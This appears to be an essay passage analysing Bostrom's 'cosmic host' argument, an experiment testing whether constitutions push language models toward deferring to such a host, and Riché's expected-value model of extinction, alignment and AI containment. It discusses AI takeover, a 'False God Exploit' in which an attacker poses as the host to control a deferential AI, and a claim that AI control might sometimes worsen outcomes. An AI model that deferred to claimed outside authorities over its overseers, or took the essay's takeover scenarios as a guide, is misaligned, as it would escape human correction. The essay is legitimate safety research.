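He thinks humans are fairly easy to satisfy. Most of us would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of 100 galaxies. An AI that valued every galaxy equally would be indifferent, because the expected number is one in both cases. If value grew with the square root of the number of galaxies, the certain galaxy would be worth 1 and the gamble only 0.1. Given 100 galaxies, an AI that got 99% of what it wanted from the first could leave the rest to others and lose almost nothing, while one that valued each galaxy equally would lose 99% of what it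 could have had.

If alignment failures usually produce AIs that want as much as they can get, the host has a reason to hope that we solve alignment. This assumes that we would give an aligned AI the preferences most people have. A total utilitarian who values each extra galaxy of happy lives as much as the last is as hard to satisfy as a paperclip maximizer. Bostrom also notes that making an AI easy to satisfy might be simpler than aligning it fully with what humans want, and the host might be content with such an AI.

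In the opposite case, failures nearly always produce AIs with the same goal, and most of the host's members are such AIs. They would welcome another AI with their goal, however greedy, and might well prefer that we fail. Bostrom thinks that if failures can instead produce several competing goals, the host's members may prefer that we succeed.

That last step needs more support. Suppose there are ten equally common kinds of misaligned AI in the host, each of which values every galaxy equally. If we fail to align our AI, it has a one in ten chance of sharing any given kind's goal, so each kind can expect 10% of our galaxies. If we succeed, and our AI keeps 10% for humans and splits the rest equally among the ten goals, each kind gets 9%, so all ten would slightly prefer us to fail.

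The result changes if a greedy newcomer would waste resources on conflict, or if each AI's goal refers to itself. Bostrom gives the example of superintelligences that each want high reward for themselves. A newcomer that wanted high reward for itself would do nothing for them, so they would much prefer one that wanted them to have it. We can't tell whether the host ranks aligned expansion above misaligned expansion without knowing which of these cases is closest to the truth.

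### Five assumptions

The argument for deference requires five claims to be true. *ECL pilled models write constitutions for ASI*, a 2026 account of an experiment on language models, follows an earlier critique in ordering them so that each depends on the one before. First, advanced minds have to be rational in something like our sense. Second, some of them have to be able to coordinate on a large scale. Third, they have to have stable preferences about the cosmos in general, not just their own territory. Fourth, some of those preferences have to be ones we ought to follow, or would be wise to. Fifth, a superintelligence has to be able to find out what they are.

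If each of the five rungs has a 70% chance of holding given the ones below it, the chance that all five hold is 17%. At 90% each, it is 59%. Bostrom could accept the lower figure, since he thinks cosmic cooperation is worth some investment even if it has only a small chance of working. That is a good reason to make modest preparations, but a much weaker reason to hurry to build superintelligence.

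The third rung looks less secure than Bostrom's draft suggests. An advanced civilization might think it wrong to interfere with others, or might be waiting for the universe to cool and only want to keep intruders out. If most powerful civilizations are like this, the ones with wishes about Earth could be a small minority, and it isn't obvious why their wishes should bind us.

#### When is a rule a norm?

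The critique defines a norm as a standard that several parties expect each other to keep and that lasts because they reward or restrain one another. A rule that holds only because someone much stronger can impose it with almost no effort is domination.

Such norms might form across space in three ways. Civilizations that meet can negotiate, at least about what each side can check. A strong civilization can influence places it doesn't govern, as empires on Earth have done, if that takes fewer resources than conquering them. And civilizations that never meet can coordinate through evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), if they reason alike.

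The first two ways easily turn into domination when one side is far stronger, and a civilization that had just built its first superintelligence would probably be the weaker side. Simulators are an extreme case, since nobody inside a simulation can restrain them. We would still have prudential reasons to do what they wanted, but much less moral reason. The third way is closer to a real norm because nobody can force anyone, but it is also the most speculative.

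Bostrom raises a related problem with his own theory. If powerful actors have the most influence on norms, and norms determine what is right, the weak may get nothing. He answers that norms protecting the weak can still arise through compassion or bargains that elites strike to win support. That has happened on Earth, but elites here have always needed other people's labour or loyalty, whereas a cosmic host would need nothing from us.

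### Acting on norms nobody knows

It is hard to practise humility toward the host without some idea of what it wants, but Bostrom thinks we can guess. In the 2022 draft, he suggests that we avoid harming things the host probably cares about, cooperate where everyone can gain, and be modest and willing to learn. He also suggests securing resources and later putting them under the control of cosmic norms, which might mean preventing extinction and building AI. The norms might have a short version that anyone can understand, such as "Loving kindness".

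The critique has its own list of norms that very different minds might share, including not deceiving oneself, giving some weight to every being that can be harmed, putting the prevention of extreme suffering first, and avoiding steps that can't be undone.

Most of this is what a decent person would want from a superintelligence anyway. The guesses that go beyond ordinary decency can conflict. Securing galaxies for the host is nearly irreversible, so a civilization that followed Bostrom's advice on resources might break the rule about caution. Neither list includes a way to decide which norm takes priority.

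A superintelligence might be better than we are at judging whether the host exists and whether we live in a simulation, but it may need evidence that reasoning alone can't supply. One option is to give cosmic norms a small weight in the AI's decisions at first, and increase it only as evidence for the host accumulates. This keeps most of the benefit if Bostrom is right and loses little if he is wrong.

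#### Who speaks for the host?

When two copies of Claude Opus 4.1 debated the idea in the experiment, one of their criticisms was that it avoids politics. If nobody knows the host's norms, whoever writes the AI's instructions decides what deference means in practice and can present a contested choice as the host's preference. For example, Bostrom suggests the host would be more comfortable with a pause that a leading company chooses for itself than with one that the public wins through its governments. Plenty of people would object to that as a policy proposal, and attributing the preference to a host doesn't weaken their objection.

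Google's Gemini described a "False God Exploit", in which an attacker convinces an AI that they speak for the host and so gains control of it through its willingness to defer. The attacker could be a person on Earth, a rival AI or the sender of an alien message.

Deference would also mean different things for different hosts. According to Opus 4.1, obeying powerful aliens would be mostly a matter of survival, while learning that we are simulated would change our picture of reality so much that we would have to rethink our values. Simulators might expect us to do that rethinking ourselves. Bostrom's draft treats both kinds of host together, so it gives little guidance to an AI that discovers which one it is facing.

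### An experiment with language models

Whether an AI would accept a cosmic host's authority is partly an empirical question. *ECL pilled models write constitutions for ASI* tested whether written instructions could make language models favour such a host. It started with 37 clauses modelled on the constitution, or list of guiding principles, that the AI company Anthropic had published for its Claude models. Language models playing six delegates proposed amendments to every clause. According to the project's website, *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, five delegates represented human schools of ethics, from Kant's to the Kyoto School of Japanese philosophy, and the sixth represented the host. Another model then combined the amendments into two final constitutions, one assuming a 10% chance that the host exists and the other a 90% chance.

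The models answered 30 dilemmas based on science fiction, fantasy and indigenous stories, with or without a constitution to read first. In each, they chose among an answer that put human welfare first, one that put reducing suffering first and one that followed the host's presumed wishes. Most models answered the full set three times.

With no constitution, Gemini 3 Pro chose the host's answer 18% of the time. This rose by 17 percentage points with the 90% constitution and fell by 15 with the 10% constitution. Claude Opus 4.6 rose only from 7% to 10% with the 90% constitution. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 moved away from the host's answers. With no constitution, OpenAI's models tended to put reducing suffering first and Claude models tended to put humans first, and adding a constitution mostly didn't change this.

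#### Decision theory without the aliens

Gemini might have been reacting to talk of aliens and simulations rather than following the argument. To check this, the author wrote another constitution that left out the host, aliens, simulations and human welfare. It kept only the decision theory, which told the model to choose policies that it would want all agents in similar positions to adopt, and to stick to its commitments. The table shows how many percentage points each model moved towards the host's answers, compared with having no constitution:

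| Model | 90% constitution | Decision theory only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | +17 | +25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +12 | +26 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct (an open model) | +7 | +20 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +3 | +6 |

All four moved further without the cosmic language. The author takes this as evidence that Gemini was responding to the structure of the reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro also moved 29 points towards evidential decision theory (EDT) on a separate set of questions about Newcomb's problem when given the 90% constitution. OLMo moved towards causal decision theory (CDT) on the same questions, so its shift in the table may not come from following the argument.

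However, the decision-theory constitution also lacked the 90% version's rule that preventing extreme suffering comes before everything else. In one dilemma, keeping an engine running would serve cosmic coordination but cause intense suffering to trillions of simulated beings. Several models that had chosen the host's answer without a constitution switched to preventing the suffering when given the 90% version. One of them, a version of the Chinese model Qwen3, argued that tolerating such suffering would destroy the trust on which cosmic cooperation depends. Removing the rule could therefore account for some of the extra movement in the right-hand column.

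#### How much can it tell us?

With 30 dilemmas, a 17-point change means about five different answers, and a 3-point change means about one. Repeating each dilemma three times adds little, because a model tends to give similar answers each time. Language models also wrote most of the constitutions and all of the dilemmas, so the experiment partly measures how one model responds to another's writing. The author suggests testing whether Gemini follows the argument by using a constitution with the same length and structure but scrambled reasoning, but nobody tried this.

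Gemini 3 Pro may even have misread its instructions. In panel discussions with Claude and GPT models, it twice treated the 10% constitution as if it expressed 90% confidence in the host. The other two models corrected it by quoting the text, and in one discussion it accused them of making up a "more comfortable document".

The models read the constitutions but were not trained on them, so the results are weak evidence of what a company could achieve if it set out to build a deferential AI. Their existing training did seem to make them resist the idea. In the debate between two copies of Opus 4.1, the one told to be more sympathetic to the host had essentially given in by the 24th turn. But that resistance may not be stable from one version to the next. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which replaced Gemini 3 Pro in March 2026, was already less inclined to choose the host's answers when it had no constitution,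 and newer models have since replaced all the Claude, Gemini and GPT models in the experiment.

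## When do these considerations reorder Earth's outcomes?

The usual ranking has misaligned expansion and extinction without a successor tied for last. Whether that tie holds depends on three numbers. Score aligned expansion as 1 and empty space as 0. Let r be the recovered share, v the value that other civilizations would get from the space as a fraction of what aligned expansion would get from it, and m the value of misaligned expansion. If humanity dies out, its share of space ends up worth r × v. If a misaligned AI settles that space, it is worth m. In impartial terms, extinction is therefore the better of the two whenever

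r × v > m

Riché uses 0.84 for r and 0.9 for v, which makes r × v about 0.76. If misaligned expansion is worth nothing, extinction is better by about three quarters of the total value at stake. In a nearly empty universe, with r at 0.01 and v unchanged, r × v is only 0.009. Extinction is still better, but by so little that almost any value in the AI's future would reverse the order.

The table gives the value a misaligned future would need to reach to outrank extinction:

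| Recovered share (r) | v = 0.9 | v = 0.5 | v = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.008 |
| 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.006 |
| 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.005 | 0.0001 |

Someone who thinks a misaligned AI's future would be worth 5% as much as an aligned AI's should prefer extinction in the four top-left cells and misaligned expansion in the other five. If alien rule would be worse than an empty universe, v is negative, and even a worthless AI future is better than extinction.

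### What the aliens lose

We could also measure each outcome against a universe where Earth never expands. Extinction then scores 0. With r × v at 0.76, aligned expansion scores only 0.24, because most of the space would have gone to good use anyway, and misaligned expansion scores −0.76. This is why Riché calls letting a misaligned AGI loose "strongly negative" even though he gives its future no value of its own. The order of the outcomes is the same on both scales. (It would be a mistake to subtract the aliens' loss from m and then also credit extinction with r × v, since that counts the same loss twice.)

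A misaligned AI could do further damage if it also took space that aliens would have reached first. If it conquered extra territory half as large as Earth's share, and v were 0.9, the aliens would lose another 0.45 and misaligned expansion would fall to −0.45 on the original scale. The models behind the estimates of r assume that every civilization keeps what it reaches first, so they understate the harm of misaligned expansion if attackers can win.

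We can use the same numbers to weigh one danger against the other. Replacing a misaligned expansion with an aligned one gains 1 − m, and replacing an extinction with an aligned expansion gains 1 − r × v. If m is 0 and r × v is 0.76, the first gain is about four times the second, so it would be worth accepting up to four percentage points of extra extinction risk to reduce the risk of misaligned expansion by one point. If r is instead 0.64 and v is 1, the ratio is a little under three.

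Finnveden describes a much milder trade, in which a civilization shifts some of its effort so that its risk of AI takeover falls by 0.1 percentage points and its risk of extinction from other causes rises by 0.1001 percentage points. Its chance of survival falls by only 0.0001 percentage points, but in about one world in a thousand it leaves behind empty space that an AI would otherwise have held. If m is 0, this trade is worthwhile when r × v is above about one in a thousand, a much easier threshold to accept than 0.76.

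These considerations apply only to AIs that settle space. An AI that killed everyone and then broke down or stayed on Earth would leave the galaxies open to other civilizations, just as a plague that caused human extinction would.

### Riché's model

Riché combines these considerations in a single formula. Let S be the probability that Earth's civilization expands, P(A|S) the probability that it is aligned if it does, and C the value of what happens if it doesn't. The expected value of the future is

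U = S × P(A|S) + (1 − S) × C

Misaligned expansion contributes nothing, so it doesn't appear. C is the value that other civilizations would get from Earth's share.

In his optimistic case, the overall chance of alignment (A) is 50%, and an aligned civilization always expands. The other 50% splits evenly between misaligned expansion and no expansion, so S is 0.75 and P(A|S) is 0.5/0.75, or about 0.67. If others would not use the space, C is 0 and U is 0.5. If they would use it, he calculates C by first multiplying r by the relative value of alien futures, 0.84 × 0.9, and rounding the result to 0.75. He then multiplies by 0.67, because he expects other civilizations to fail at alignment about as often as we do. That makes C 0.5 and raises U to 0.625.

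This last step corrects the value of v in the simple test. Riché's 90% is the value of alien futures relative to Earth's average future, failures included, whereas v is their value relative to aligned expansion. If aliens succeed two times in three, v should therefore be 0.6, not 0.9, and extinction is worth about 0.5 instead of 0.76. Extinction still ranks well above a worthless AI future.

The model then shows what it is worth to change each probability slightly. Preventing extinction, with the odds of alignment held fixed, gains P(A|S) − C for each unit of probability moved. Making an expanding civilization aligned gains 1. Stopping a misaligned AI from expanding gains C, because others then get the space. Riché also gives a version that allows for some probabilities being harder to change than others. It assumes that a given effort shifts the odds by a constant factor, so a probability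 near 50% moves more easily than one near 0 or 1:

| | C = 0 | C = 0.5 | C = 0, adjusted for difficulty | C = 0.5, adjusted for difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing extinction | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Improving alignment | 1 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Keeping a misaligned AI from expanding | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.12 |

Preventing extinction loses three quarters of its value when C rises to 0.5, while alignment work keeps all of its value. Containing a misaligned AI goes from worthless to more than half as valuable as alignment work. (The adjustment is a little generous to containment. Moving the odds of alignment matters in the three quarters of futures where Earth expands, but moving the odds of containment matters only in the half without alignment. Allowing for that makes containment about 38% as valuable as alignment work, where the table implies 56%.)

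#### Could we stop a misaligned AI from expanding?

Riché calls this kind of work "Plan B" because it matters only if alignment fails. One idea is to train an AI from the start towards the goals we would want it to have if it turned out misaligned, such as a lack of interest in space. If alignment succeeded, the AI would accept correction, and its makers could give it better goals.

He also gives reasons why a misaligned AI might fail to expand anyway. Destroying humanity is easier than destroying it and surviving, because machines will probably automate the intellectual work needed for an attack before the physical work needed to keep computers running. Developers may also train early systems not to value their own survival. And if AIs fought each other in milliseconds, they would have little time to think, which could make each much less capable than usual.

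These are better reasons to doubt that expansion is certain than to think we can prevent it. A misaligned AI's training gave it goals that nobody intended, so we can't count on it having learned the limit we most wanted it to learn. Even an AI with modest goals might expand to protect itself.

More disturbingly, Riché suggests that AI control, the effort to keep misaligned AIs from doing harm, could sometimes make the outcome worse. Control is most likely to stop weak early AIs, which might have killed everyone without ever leaving Earth. In the model, stopping such an AI replaces an outcome worth C with a future that has probability p of being aligned, so it is a gain only if p is above C. If C is 0.5 and we learn from the near miss that our chance of alignment is only 30%, stopping the AI would be a loss. This calculation leaves out the people the AI would have killed. Riché thinks control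 work is unlikely to be harmful overall, and early control could also improve alignment by giving researchers time and useful AI labour.

### How far can we trust the model?

Riché sets C at 75% of Earth's own expected value, so the gain from preventing extinction is always 25% of P(A|S). Extinction can therefore never be better than expansion, however bad we are at alignment. In his pessimistic case, for example, the overall chance of alignment is 1% and P(A|S) is about 0.02, but C is only 0.015 because he assumes that aliens almost never succeed at alignment either.

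Suppose instead that humans are unusually bad at alignment. If two thirds of alien civilizations succeed at it, as Soares guesses, and their ideals are as good as ours, C is 0.84 × 0.67, or 0.56. Keeping a misaligned AI from expanding is then worth nearly 40 times as much as in Riché's pessimistic case. Preventing extinction has a value of 0.02 − 0.56, or −0.54, so it does harm in impartial terms. Riché accepts that people with this view would value alien futures above Earth's. Soares avoids this conclusion by rating alien ideals far below ours.

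So it matters why someone is pessimistic about alignment. If alignment is hard for any species, other civilizations face the same difficulty, and C should fall along with P(A|S). If the trouble is that our companies are racing or our governments are slow, only P(A|S) should fall. Most pessimists give reasons of both kinds.

The model also gives misaligned futures a value of zero. If we give them a value of m instead, improving alignment gains 1 − m and containment gains C − m. In the optimistic case, containment remains useful unless m is above 0.5. In the pessimistic case, C is so low that containment would be harmful if a misaligned future were worth 2% of an aligned one. (Aliens' misaligned futures would then have value too, which raises the limit to about 6%.) People disagree about the sign of m. Greenblatt and Christiano have argued that misaligned AIs might create some value, while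 Wei Dai and Kokotajlo have raised the possibility that their futures could have negative value. An AI that took over would probably be one whose values people had failed to shape, and takeover is easier for an AI willing to lie and kill. Both are reasons to think m is low, but neither shows that it is zero.

The third weak point is r. The 84% applies only to people who count their exact copies' decisions, as followers of evidential decision theory (EDT) do, or who accept the self-indication assumption (SIA). For anyone else, r is at most 0.01 under the 2019 simulation's starting assumptions, so the C = 0 columns are nearly right. Under Cook's starting assumptions, r could be as high as 0.5, which would make C 0.3 and leave preventing extinction with a little over half its value.

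The effect has a limit even for people who accept all of Riché's assumptions. In the symposium that Tremlett organised, MacAskill suggested that replacement by aliens could reduce the value of preventing extinction by at most a factor of ten, and Riché agreed. A larger reduction would require evidence that alien civilizations are even more common, which might come from learning that advanced life can arise around red dwarfs or that another intelligent species would soon evolve on Earth.

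### A minor adjustment or a radical one?

Finnveden thinks the effect on priorities is minor, and expects preventing extinction from causes other than AI to keep at least half its value. Finnveden and Riché differ mainly over v, the value of alien futures relative to ours. Riché starts by assuming that alien futures are nearly as good as ours, while Finnveden starts with someone who gives alien values no weight, and doubts that evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) would raise that person's v above 0.5.

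If r is 0.9, counting a possible new species from Earth, and v is 0.5, the loss from extinction falls from 1 to 0.55. If v is 1, the loss falls to 0.1, the same tenfold reduction that MacAskill gave as the limit. Finnveden adds that this larger reduction applies only to people who think value rises roughly in proportion to resources. Anyone who gives some weight to other views should adjust their priorities less.

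Combining ideas from Derek Parfit and Peter Singer leads to a far more radical conclusion. Parfit thought the difference between a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity and one that kills everyone is greater than the difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, because only extinction destroys the whole future. Singer argues that a being's species doesn't determine how much its interests matter. If astronomers found a civilization on a planet around a nearby star, civilizations would have to be common, and another one would fill any space we left. If their lives matter as much as ours, human extinction would no longer destroy the whole future, and the war that kills 99% would be nearly as bad as the one that kills everyone.

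This argument works only if aliens would make up for almost all of the loss. The 50 million billion people who could live on Earth over the next 400 million years are about 6 million times as many as would die in the war that kills 99% of humanity. Parfit's ordering therefore survives unless aliens would make up for all but about one part in 6 million of the loss, and no estimate of r × v is close to that. The argument also treats civilizations as interchangeable, so it fails if variety among them is valuable in itself.

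Supporters of this argument also conclude that we should take bigger risks. Bostrom's earlier Maxipok rule was to maximize the probability of an acceptable outcome, meaning one that avoids existential catastrophe. If extinction is no longer so much worse than a mediocre future, we should be more willing to gamble on technologies that could either destroy us or make the future wonderful, as AI and biotechnology both seem able to do.

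But the two gambles differ in what happens if they fail. Suppose each has a 10% chance of leading to aligned expansion. If the biotechnology fails, it kills everyone and leaves the space to others, so with C at 0.5 the gamble is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.55. If the AI fails, it takes the space for itself, so that gamble is worth only 0.1. In an empty universe, both would be worth 0.1. A crowded universe therefore reduces the expected loss from risking extinction, but not from risking a misaligned AI that expands.

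*Beyond Existential Risk* gives other reasons to doubt Maxipok. It argues against treating the value of the future as all or nothing, partly because different groups may end up dividing its resources. Alien neighbours would be another group with a share. The paper also argues that values and institutions could be locked in during this century, so people could improve the far future in ways other than preventing catastrophe.

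### Why preventing extinction still matters to people now alive

If everyone on Earth dies, nothing aliens do later compensates the victims. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves about 80 million people in expectation, whatever r and v are. Riché's 75% reduction applies only to value in the distant future.

That first part alone would justify a great deal of work. MacAskill pointed out in the symposium that the US government values a statistical life at around $10 million when deciding what to spend on reducing small risks of death. At that rate, Americans would pay over $1 trillion to lower the risk of a catastrophe that kills all of them by a tenth of a percentage point. He doesn't expect anyone to spend that much, but he thinks the figure shows how much hidden demand there is.

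Tremlett doubted that the figure applies at this scale, since officials designed it for much smaller choices. Another participant noted that governments spend far more per life on air safety than on preventing disease, so the official figure may not reflect what the public wants. Both are fair objections to the trillion-dollar estimate, but they don't cast doubt on the claim that people have ordinary reasons to prevent extinction.

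MacAskill also expects work on preventing extinction to attract more support as the dangers become clearer, because so many people want to avoid dying. Hardly anyone has a personal interest in how distant galaxies are used, or in whether a misaligned AI's future is slightly better or worse, so he thinks those problems are likely to stay neglected and an extra person could do more good working on them. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen replied that extinction is permanent, while improvements to values and institutions could easily fade. MacAskill answered that some improvements could become permanent too, because AGI could enforce institutions indefinitely.

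The probability of extinction also limits how much prevention can achieve. MacAskill distinguishes human extinction from total extinction, in which no intelligent life from Earth survives, whether biological or artificial. One participant put the chance of total extinction this century well below 1%. MacAskill put it at 1–5%, counting disasters that kill humans and most other mammals and after which no technological species evolves. In Riché's optimistic case, removing a 3% risk of extinction would raise U by 0.02 if C is 0 and by 0.005 if C is 0.5. For either value of C, it would also save about 240 million people now alive, in expectation.

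In practice the two kinds of value are hard to separate. Riché estimates that in 2024 the funder Open Philanthropy gave 4.0% of its grant money to biosecurity and pandemic preparedness and 18.4% to risks from advanced AI. Biosecurity also helps prevent pandemics that kill millions without coming close to causing extinction. A funder who fully accepted his argument might move some money from biosecurity to alignment, but would still have good reason to fund most of the biosecurity work.

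### Four rankings

The table ranks the four outcomes under four sets of assumptions. The first three columns are impartial, with aligned expansion at 100, misaligned expansion at 0 and humanity's life at home worth 1. The second column uses r = 0.84 and v = 0.6, and the third uses r = 0.84 and v = 0.01. The fourth column shows the average years of life left for people now alive, using Bostrom's figures and the guess in Redwood Research's notes that half of all people would die in a takeover. The bottom row shows how likely alignment has to be for launching a superintelligence to be better than permanent restraint, if the launch otherwise ends in misaligned expansion:

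| | Empty universe | Crowded universe, similar values | Crowded universe, much worse values | People now alive only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned expansion | 1st (100) | 1st (100) | 1st (100) | 1st (1,400 years) |
| Permanent restraint | 2nd (1) | 2nd (51) | 2nd (1.8) | 2nd (40 years) |
| Extinction without a successor | Joint 3rd (0) | 3rd (50) | 3rd (0.8) | 4th (0 years) |
| Misaligned expansion | Joint 3rd (0) | 4th (0) | 4th (0) | 3rd (20 years) |
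| Chance of alignment needed | 1% | 51% | 1.8% | 1.4% |

Aligned expansion comes first and permanent restraint second in every column, and only the bottom two places change. But the gaps between the outcomes change enormously. Someone who believes the second column should want better than even odds of alignment before launching a superintelligence, while someone who believes any of the others could accept odds of one in fifty. (The table leaves out the risk that neighbours eventually overpower a humanity that chose restraint.)

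The required chance of alignment also depends on how likely a misaligned AI is to expand. If it expanded only half the time, a failed launch in the second column would be worth 25 on average, and the required chance would drop from 51% to about 35%.

Small changes in the assumed values would alter the order in the third column. If the AI merely let humanity keep its home, a misaligned future would be worth 1 on this scale and would outrank extinction. At 2, it would also outrank restraint. If alien rule were slightly worse than nothing (v = −0.05), restraint would fall to about −3 and extinction to about −4, and misaligned expansion would come second even if it were worth 0.

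The first column assumes that no other intelligent species evolves on Earth. If there were a 40% chance that one would evolve and settle the same space, and its future were worth 60 on average, extinction would score 24 and beat permanent restraint, because humans who stayed on Earth would block the new species. This result is strange, and it applies only to permanent restraint, not to a pause.

Anyone unsure which column is right can't simply average the scores, because a score of 100 stands for different amounts of space in different columns. In an empty universe, it means the whole reachable universe. In a crowded one, Earth's descendants might get about 5% of that. If someone gives the first two columns equal probability and ignores copies, the empty universe gets 20 times the weight, and extinction scores about 2 instead of 25. Someone who counts copies would give the crowded universe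 much more weight, and might end up close to the second column's scores. So people who agree about the aliens, including how good their future would be, can still disagree about whether a 10% chance of alignment is good enough to launch.
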